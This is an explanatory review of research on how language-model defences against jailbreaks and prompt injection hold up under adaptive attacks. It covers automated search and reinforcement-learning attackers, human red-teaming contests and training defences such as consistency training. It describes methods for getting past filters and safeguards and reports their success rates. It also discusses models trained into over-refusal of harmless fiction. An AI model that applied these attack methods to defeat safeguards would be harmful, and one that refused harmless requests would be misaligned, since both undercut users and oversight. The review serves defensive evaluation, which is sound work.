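Researchers often design language model defences to stop known attacks, then test them on the same attacks or similar ones. Image researchers had already learned to distrust such tests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran stronger attacks against twelve published defences. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

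### The defences

The twelve defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences change the text around a request. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. RPO adds an instruction that an optimiser has tuned to block known jailbreaks.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections.
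- Filters are separate classifiers that check text on its way into or out of the model and block anything they flag. The four in the study are Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an AI assistant twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

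The study used two main benchmarks. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel bookings and workplace messages, with prompt injections hidden in the material it reads. The attacks included in AgentDojo are static. Nasr and colleagues ran their own attacks on 80 of its scenarios.

### How the new attacks worked

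Gradient-based search is harder on text than on images because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable, and they used one only against RPO.

All the attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how the defended system responds, selects the most promising ones, and updates its method before proposing more. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model proposes the inputs and its weights change according to the scores. In the search version, a language model with fixed weights revises earlier attempts, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The attacker can use these grades to see which failed attempts came close, which it couldn't see from a record of success or failure alone. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.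 Human attackers followed the same four steps by hand.

For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

| Defence | Kind | Static attacks | Stronger automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
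| RPO | prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | secret knowledge | near zero | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

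A dash marks a defence without a comparable static figure. The filters' rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON's are for Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON's rates were 0% for the static attack and 89% for the search.

MELON is the clearest test of whether keeping a defence's design secret helps. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to trigger the harmful action only in the real run. Full knowledge of the design raised the success rate to 95%.

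### What the undefended models scored

The 1% figure for Spotlighting overstates how well it worked. In the detailed AgentDojo results, Spotlighting has that rate only on a model that already had MetaSecAlign training, and that model's rate was just 5% without Spotlighting. The table below shows the results for two ordinary models, where "Tasks" is the share of harmless tasks the assistant completed.

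| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Static | Search | GPT-5 Mini: tasks | Static | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
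| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 2 percentage points, so a comparison with the undefended model would have shown its weakness without any new attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even with no defence, so a static test on that model alone could have given a perfect score to a defence that had no effect.

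Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them. Most of their results support this, but Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is an exception. The search attack succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without any defence. That gap is too large to come from the choice of 80 scenarios alone. It could still come from randomness in the search, because results vary a lot from run to run and the search ran only once per scenario.

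*AttriGuard* (2026), which introduces a newer defence, compares four static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defence, two of them succeeded less than 2% of the time and the other two about 33% of the time. A defence tested only against the first two would have had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The paper suggests that developers have included these well-known attacks in training data, so newer models resist them by default. With Spotlighting, the four attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time on average, slightly more than the 16.9% with no defence.

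A defence can also look effective because the model is too weak to carry out instructions, including an attacker's. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% for a small Llama model both with and without MetaSecAlign. The undefended model completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, because it often failed to produce a valid command.

### People against programs

In 2024, a year before the retest, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* found that automated tests could miss attacks that people find. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked on each request in turn, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

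The team also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. Against the Circuit Breakers model, the automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of requests and human attackers on 51.7%. For latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training, the figures were 10.0% and 75.4%. For DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, they were 68.3% and 87.9%. For the fourth defence, Cygnet, the published success rate of automated attacks was 0%, while human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests.

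Automated scores were also poor predictors of which defence would hold up better against human attackers. Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training were less than 2 points apart under automated attacks but almost 24 points apart under human attacks. Cygnet did better than Circuit Breakers under automated attacks but worse under human ones, although Li and colleagues warn that Cygnet's published automated result may come from a different set-up.

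The human attackers had a large advantage because they could hold a conversation. All six automated attacks used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of extra turns. Two of the automated attacks, though, had access to the model's weights, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues also note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost could give a different result.

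Nasr and colleagues ran their own contest, with more than 500 participants, 40 AgentDojo challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

In the 29 scenarios where the team could compare the contest with the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people's attempts with a single run of the search. If ten people each had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do considerably better with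 several independent runs.

The contest also shows that a success rate per submission can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but participants may also have practised on the undefended version of the same task first. In three defended challenges the success rate rounds to 0.0%, so the claim that people beat every challenge must rest on very few successes there, or on a looser scoring rule that ignores whether the assistant also finished the user's task.

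Automated attackers have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from the public competition described earlier now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They describe human testing as close to saturation. But the figure of less than 1% comes from attacks that people wrote for other models, so this is another static test.

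Their own attack uses 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts between them. The target was Gemini 4 Argon without its external safeguards. When earlier Gemini models ran the attack, they succeeded in none of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon ran it, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. The success rate against the same target therefore depended on which model ran the attack and how many attempts it had. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions that the user had not asked for, so the rates measure how often the model follows the wrong instructions, not how much damage it would do.

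### Why the original tests missed the weaknesses

Nasr and colleagues blame the original results partly on small, fixed collections of attacks. Many designers train or tune a defence on such a collection and hope it will generalise. In most machine learning, a system that overfits to familiar cases can still be useful on them, but in security the attacker will switch to unfamiliar ones. The detectors that Roth and colleagues built for images failed for the same reason.

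When designers do use an optimising attack, they often run a general one from earlier work unchanged. A standard example is GCG, which uses gradients to find a short string of text that makes a model comply. Nasr and colleagues criticise such tests for using too little computation, but their own results suggest that fitting the attack to the defence matters at least as much. A full GCG run makes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts. Each of these attempts takes far more computation than a GCG query, since it involves a full run of an assistant and help from other large models, but more queries alone clearly don't make an attack stronger.

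Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had already broken eight defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several kinds of defence and found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every kind.

Reliance on static tests has persisted. The updated version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that its training cuts the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% on a newer model, and it adds GCG as an optimising attack. This is useful evidence that the method carries over to other models, but MetaSecAlign also had a static rate of about 2% before the search attack reached 96%. For assistants that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*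 (2026) still describes adaptive testing as limited in scope.

### Was the retest fair?

The most obvious objection is that Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, when many real attackers have neither the money nor the patience. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can legitimately depend on how much computation it takes to break, as encryption does, but they don't think it should count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

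This reply works well against the claim that a defence is robust, but it is less useful for judging how much the defence reduces risk in practice. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email may get only one attempt and no feedback. They could practise on another model first, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that attacks don't transfer easily between open and frontier models. To practise properly, they need access to the same model with the same defence, which is easy to get for a public product and harder for a company's internal system.

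The search attack on filters received the filter's decision and confidence score after every attempt, which helps an attacker see which changes lower the score. This is realistic for a filter that anyone can download, but a hosted service could hide its scores, limit the number of attempts or suspend accounts that trigger too many warnings. The retest did not measure how much these steps would help. The contest provides some evidence that attackers don't need the scores, because participants also beat the filters while seeing only what the assistant did.

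Another objection is that the twelve results aren't comparable, because the defences faced different attacks on different benchmarks, and the team picked the attack to suit each defence. Nasr and colleagues agree that their numbers should not be used to rank defences. *AgentSecBench* (2026) argues for testing every defence against the same fixed attack, because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. The paper leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns.

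AttriGuard tries to combine the two designs by giving an adaptive search the same 200 attempts against each defence. The search is a modified version of the one by Nasr and colleagues, and it ran on 61 AgentDojo scenarios:

| Defence | Model | Static | Adaptive | Search by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82% | 89% (on Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
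| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 25% | 96% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | – |

The results for PIGuard and MELON are close to those of the original retest, which is good evidence that the two defences' failures did not depend on one team's set-up. But for MetaSecAlign, the two success rates are 71 points apart. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain this gap, because the original search needed a median of only 37 attempts when it succeeded. The scenarios and the details of the search also differed, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

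This gap makes AttriGuard's 10% attack success rate harder to interpret. The defence reruns each step with the outside text rewritten to remove its commands, then blocks any action that the assistant no longer takes. All the successful attacks on it had the same goal, a visit to a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the budget from 200 to 500 attempts did not increase the success rate against AttriGuard, while the rate against MELON rose from 82% to 90%. These results are encouraging, but this search can succeed on 25% of scenarios where another succeeds on 96%, so AttriGuard needs a test by an outside team before 10% can count as a good estimate.

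### What remains useful

Nasr and colleagues left out an important family of defences, CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the assistant's actions before reading any outside material so that an injection can't add new steps. Against these systems, the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The retest therefore doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

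These systems can make an assistant less useful, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do. In AttriGuard's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every static attack, but it reduced the share of completed tasks from 58% to 38% and took about 14 times as long. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such systems on scenarios where the plan depends on outside material. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out a protocol for testing against attackers who know the system's rules, and argued that nobody yet knew whether these defences would hold up better than the earlier ones. Meta also recommends a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, which limits what an assistant may do so that a successful injection causes less harm.

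Nasr and colleagues still see some practical value in filters because they are easy to add and can stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers. For example, PIGuard reduced the success rate of static attacks to 1% or less on all four models in the study, and it lowered the search attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points compared with the undefended models. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 19 to 35 percentage points. A filter that blocks that much ordinary work would be hard to use, and making it less strict would probably let more attacks through.

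*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to protect embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code, much simpler than a trained classifier, that checked each reply before the user saw it. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This check works because the program can be given a list of the secrets to look for. There is no such list for harmful answers, or for emails that the user never asked the assistant to send.

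## Language models: training on attacks and testing on new ones

Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, which train a language model on attacks, failed against the stronger attacks in the 2025 retest. Other studies have trained on more varied attacks or used different training methods, but whether they did better depends on what counts as a new attack.

### Three kinds of new attack

Suppose a developer takes 100 harmful requests, uses a program to disguise each one as part of a story, and trains a model to refuse the results. A test of the retrained model can then differ from its training in three ways:

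| Test | What is new | What the attacker learns about the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | other harmful requests, disguised by the same program | nothing |
| New attack family | a kind of attack that training left out | usually nothing |
| Fresh attacker | whatever the attacker comes up with | how the model responds to each attempt |

A model can do well on new requests by recognising the attack program's style, and it may do well on a new family of attacks if that family shares the style. A fresh attacker can search for whatever the training missed, as a real attacker would. Papers call all three kinds of test "held-out", so readers can easily mistake a result on new requests for evidence about new attackers.

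### Retraining Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections. In the main tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. That text contains instructions to send the attacker something private from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

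The training works as follows:

1. Generate realistic conversations with varied tools, topics and private data.
2. Run three automated attacks to find injections that work, then have a language model use them as examples to write many thousands more.
3. For each successful injection, add a warning to the prompt against revealing private information, and collect the model's new response. Keep only responses that do the user's task and ignore the injection.
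4. Fine-tune the model on these examples, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues kept some tools out of training, including the calendar, to check that the model wasn't just learning to be careful with particular tools. They then ran a static test of 1,799 prompts, using five tools absent from training and injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

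Next they ran the automated attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. TAP has a language model revise the most promising injections, using only the target's output. Actor-Critic also uses the estimated probability that the target will obey. Beam Search adds random fragments of text to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability. The table shows how often the best injection from each attack succeeded in stealing a passport number.

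| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points over the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose whichever method works best. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email, which was in the training data, but by only 5 for the calendar, which was not. TAP also needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

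Part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% comes from scoring, since 18% is an average over many injections and 94.6% is the rate for the single best one. The rest suggests that the model had learned to resist the old injections much better than new ones. Unfamiliar tools can't explain the gap, because both tests used them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the static test.

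Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this helped the attacks written in ordinary language. A copy of Gemini 2.5 without the security training would have been a better baseline, because the comparison with Gemini 2.0 mixes the effect of the training with that of greater capability.

Adding the warning from step 3 to every prompt reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 6.2%. The same warning had already reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection probably came from the warning. The warning is also a narrow defence because it names the exact harm the test measures, and it could interfere when a user wants to share private data with someone they trust.

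These results are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. DeepMind continuously runs its attacks against new versions, but later models have remained vulnerable, as the 2026 tests of Gemini 4 Argon with teams of AI attackers showed. Those tests used different scenarios and attack budgets, so comparing them with the earlier results doesn't show how much Gemini improved.

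### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training trains a model to treat paired prompts the same way, typically a plain harmful request that it refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two forms of this training on five models that reason before they answer.

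Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the jailbreak the same response it originally gave to the plain request. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. It minimises

sum over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h(jailbreak)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain request)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The sum covers only the last few positions before the model starts to reason, usually about six. They contain formatting that is the same in both prompts.

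Each model trained on about 100 pairs. The jailbreaks came from PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. The static test used fixed jailbreaks of requests that were not in the training data. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. Each attacker trained on 15 requests, then attacked those and 85 others, with up to 40 attempts at each. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives attack success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

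| Model | Test | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | static | 12.2% (7.1–20.1) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | adaptive | 94% (87–97) | 1% (0–6) | 1% (0–6) |
| Qwen3-8B | static | 62.6% (52.8–71.5) | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | adaptive | 100% (96–100) | 30% (22–40) | 0% (0–4) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | static | 63.2% (53.3–72.1) | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) |
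| Qwen3-1.7B | adaptive | 100% (96–100) | 36% (27–46) | 14% (8–22) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | static | 30.0% (21.9–39.6) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | adaptive | 97% (91–99) | 15.3% (9–24) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | static | 73.5% (64.0–81.2) | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | adaptive | 88% (84–92) | 57% (53–61) | 33% (29–37) |

Undefended GPT-OSS-20B looks fairly robust in the static test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of requests. The number of attempts could account for much of this difference. If each attempt independently had a 12.2% chance of success, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. After ACT, the same attack procedure succeeded on 1% of requests. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than the static result, because the procedure works on the undefended model.

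ACT did less well on Gemma-4-E4B-it, where the attacker still succeeded on 33% of requests. The published interval of 29% to 37% is too narrow for a test of 100 requests, for which a standard calculation gives about 25% to 43%.

The adaptive attacker could probably have been stronger. Against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51%. As in the image tests, it is a warning sign when an attack that should be weaker succeeds more often. The attacker also started from examples of PAIR jailbreaks, the kind used in training, so its attacks may have stayed similar to those the model had already seen.

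In one case, against BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on and 6% of the others. Real attackers can practise on the request they care about, so the higher figure may be closer to the risk they pose, although 15 requests is a very small sample.

Shah and colleagues also trained the models against prompt injections, with much worse results. On Qwen3-8B with ACT, static injections succeeded 0.7% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions. A trained adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59.3% (49.8–68.1). On Gemma-4-E4B-it, the static rate was 2.0%, and the adaptive rate was 96.3% in one of the paper's tables and 100% in another. The static rates for jailbreaks and injections on the Qwen model were so close (0.0% and 0.7%) that nobody could have predicted from them the difference between the adaptive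 rates (0% and 59.3%).

ACT's protection against jailbreaks came at some cost. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by between 2.7 and 7.9 points.

### How much the baseline and the attacker matter

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT memorises the surface form of its training examples because it trains on a fixed set of responses. In their alternative, the model writes a new response to the jailbreak at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and estimates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. For token yₜ, the difference between the two models is

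δₜ = log p(yₜ | jailbreak, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

Training reduces this difference on average, so the model gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

The static test used new requests in the same PAIR format. With the new method, the attack success rates were 0% on Qwen3-4B, 0% on Qwen3-8B and 1% on GPT-OSS-20B. With BCT, they were 0%, 4% and 0%. An attacker trained against each model then succeeded on 0% of requests on Qwen3-4B with the new method and 12% with BCT, which supports the memorisation argument. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 1% and 4%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 requests.

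The paper gives conflicting averages for BCT under this attacker. The abstract gives a defence success rate of 87%, the introduction an attack success rate of 87%, and the results section an attack success rate of 5%. Only the 5% figure fits the results for individual models.

Shah and colleagues measured 30% for BCT on Qwen3-8B, against 4% here. The results differ even though the two studies share authors, and both trained on about 100 PAIR jailbreaks and used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5-7B attacker. Differences in training settings, attackers or judges could explain the gap. A claim that a defence withstood "an adaptive attacker" therefore needs details of that attacker, and preferably its results on a system that other researchers have also tested.

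The BCT baseline may also be badly tuned in some cases. In the study by Han and colleagues, BCT reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability. Shah and colleagues' BCT version of the same model still scored 80.7% on MMLU, down from 83.1% before training.

### Collected attacks or a learning attacker

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, asked whether the source of the training attacks matters. They trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward for each rewrite was

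R = (1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × I

where r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, s and c measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and I measures how well it fulfils the original request. Multiplying by I stops the attacker from earning a reward by asking for something harmless instead.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse the successful rewrites, then repeated the same training procedure with a collection of PAIR jailbreaks instead. The table shows StrongREJECT scores averaged over two sets of 100 requests. Scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. TAP here is the jailbreak version of the attack used on Gemini, AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks through repeated mutation, and PAP uses persuasion techniques.

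| Attack | No defence | Trained on PAIR | Trained on the learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The PAIR-trained model's overall average is 28.6% below the undefended model's, and the average for the model trained on the learning attacker's rewrites is 43.2% below. But most of the PAIR-trained model's reduction comes from PAIR itself. Without the PAIR row, the reductions are about 9% and 51%. Training on one collected family therefore gave almost no protection against the others, while training on the learning attacker's rewrites protected against three of the four. A mixture of several collected families might have done better than PAIR alone, but the experiment didn't include one.

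CHASE also shows how a static result can make a defence look stronger than it is. The retrained model had an attack success rate of 0% on stored PAIR jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, which the paper says matches the best published results. It gives no rate for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. When Markasserithodi and colleagues ran PAIR live on JailbreakBench requests, so that it could react to refusals, the model refused only 11% of the time, the same as before training. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.71 to 0.57 because the answers became less specific or convincing.

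Two more rounds of attack and defence lowered the average score across the five standard attacks to 0.16 and then 0.12. Each round began by training the attacker further against the latest defender. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average quality of its results fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Markasserithodi and colleagues read this as a sign that the defence is converging. On JailbreakBench, however, the attacker's score barely changed between the last two rounds, from 0.311 to 0.306. The final defender was tested only on the standard attacks, not against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's last defender failed that kind of test.

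### Training without any attacks

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report that a model may need no jailbreak examples at all. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that decide which parts of the text to combine. While the model reads a prompt, a small function multiplies the output of each selected head by

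α = exp[λ × tanh(z)]

where z depends on what the head is currently looking for. Since λ = log 5, a head's output can shrink to a fifth of its normal size or grow to five times it. Training chooses which 20% of the heads to adjust and how.

In the main experiment, Obidov and colleagues divided the 15 harmful training examples equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. They then repeated the training with only one kind at a time, always with 15 harmless examples. They tested each version on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attack types. The figures are averages over five models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

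| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The version trained on plain requests had no disguises to memorise, so it must have learned something more general, probably a stronger form of the refusals the models already gave. Training on the three attack families therefore seems to have added almost nothing.

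Many of the nine attack types are similar. The three-family training left out six of them, but five of those six use the model's gradients to search for strings of text, as GCG does. Only the sixth, PAIR, works in a clearly different way. Good results on the other five are therefore limited evidence of robustness to new families of attack.

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, using the version of the defence trained on plain requests. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, and on DeepSeek-7B it was about 72%. The rate fell most on DeepSeek-7B under GCG, from 92.8% on the fixed prompts to 71.5% on the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B under PAIR, it fell from 98.3% to 78.3%, while the undefended model rejected 71.5%. The defence's lead there shrank from 27 points to 7, and with 235 prompts a 7-point lead could be due to chance.

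These results seem to conflict with CHASE, where training on PAIR alone hardly helped against other families. AttentionSwitch learns only tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the model's size, which may leave it less room to memorise a particular style. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different models, attacks and scoring.

### Defences that keep learning

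The defences described so far stop learning once training ends. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents one that keeps learning during use. A small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model. Whenever the main model refuses a prompt, the defence treats that prompt as an attack and trains the rewriter to make the main model more likely to refuse similar ones. The rewriter updates after every five prompts.

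An attacker who keeps revising one jailbreak sends a long series of similar prompts, so the rewriter could overfit to them. Kaneko and colleagues try to prevent this in three ways. A penalty discourages the rewriter's weights from moving far from their starting values. Each update also includes a random sample of old training prompts, both harmful and harmless. Finally, the defence keeps a running average of past updates and splits each new gradient g into a part that points in the same direction as this average, g∥, and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. The rewriter then uses

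g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ = 0.01, which removes 99% of the part that repeats earlier updates.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the rewriter on new attack families by leaving the attack under test out of its initial training. In one set of results, AutoDAN's harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard was 0.67 with no defence, 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with online learning, so the fixed rewriter generalised to some extent. The further drop with online learning is harder to compare with other results because the rewriter learned from AutoDAN prompts during the test. In a service that receives only a few attacks of one kind, the rewriter would have fewer examples to learn from.

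Because the defence learns only from refusals, it also learns nothing from attacks that succeed. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on another model and sends only the finished prompt could avoid triggering any updates. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the rewriter learns to encourage such refusals, although the replayed harmless prompts should limit this effect.

### Telling a general rule from memorised attacks

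The basic design of the CHASE experiment suits this question because it changes only the source of the training attacks and tests both models on attack families that neither trained on. AttentionSwitch adds a useful control, training on plain requests, which shows how much a model can improve without learning anything about attacks.

A model can also generalise by learning a rule that is too broad, which only testing on harmless prompts that resemble attacks will reveal. The CHASE model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44.4% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. It complied with 8% of harmless requests set in games or stories. Obidov and colleagues found that undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused just 7.6% of the XSTest requests, although they used a different judge. The training seems to have taught the CHASE model to refuse requests framed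 as fiction, which many jailbreaks use, as well as harmful requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, but people who write fiction might disagree. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

Another way to test a defence is to interfere with the process it might depend on. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning towards a harmful answer. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while those trained with BCT usually answered. This suggests that BCT had tied refusal to the safe reasoning in its training examples, whereas ACT had changed how the model initially processes the request. Neither method had trained on this manipulation, so this also tests them on a new family of attacks.

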